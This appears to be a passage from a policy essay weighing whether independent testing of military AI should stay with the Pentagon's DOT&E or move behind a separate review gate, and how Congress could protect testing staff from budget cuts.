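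The best argument for integration is that Congress can judge the cuts against a legal standard. It gave DOT&E specific duties, so it can ask whether 45 people are enough to carry them out. It ordered GAO's audit, and section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to do the job. But "enough" is vague, and the requirement did not stop the Pentagon from proposing its two-thirds cut to DOT&E's budget.

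The best argument for a separate gate is that every high-risk AI system would need a specialist's signature, even when reviewers were scarce. DOT&E can drop a smaller programme from its list when it runs short of staff, and the programme goes ahead without it. With a separate gate, a shortage would hold systems up, so commanders who wanted them would have a reason to press for more reviewers. A Secretary who wanted to escape all outside testing would also have to weaken two offices instead of one.

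A Secretary in a hurry could still waive the signature, unless a statute limited waivers and made the Secretary report each one to Congress.

One advantage of early fielding is that a Secretary cannot easily hide a fault that thousands of soldiers can see. This doesn't help when a model misses tanks without the soldiers noticing. The testers who would search the recordings for the missed tanks could lose their jobs in the next round of cuts.

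Congress could protect an AI office's position, as it did for the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the services. That unit also moved around the hierarchy until a law required its director to report directly to the Secretary. The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers could consider a similar rule for CDAO. The rule would secure the office's access to the Secretary but would not guarantee it staff, as DOT&E's case shows.

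DOT&E is still the safer place for independent AI testers because the law already separates it from the buyers and requires it to report. Congress would have to create both requirements for a new office. But the advantage is small unless Congress also protects DOT&E's staff. It could set a minimum number of civilian posts, reserve some for AI specialists, and require notice whenever DOT&E drops an AI programme from its list. A Secretary could not then cut posts below the minimum by memo, though any fixed number would be somewhat arbitrary and would need revision as the work changed.
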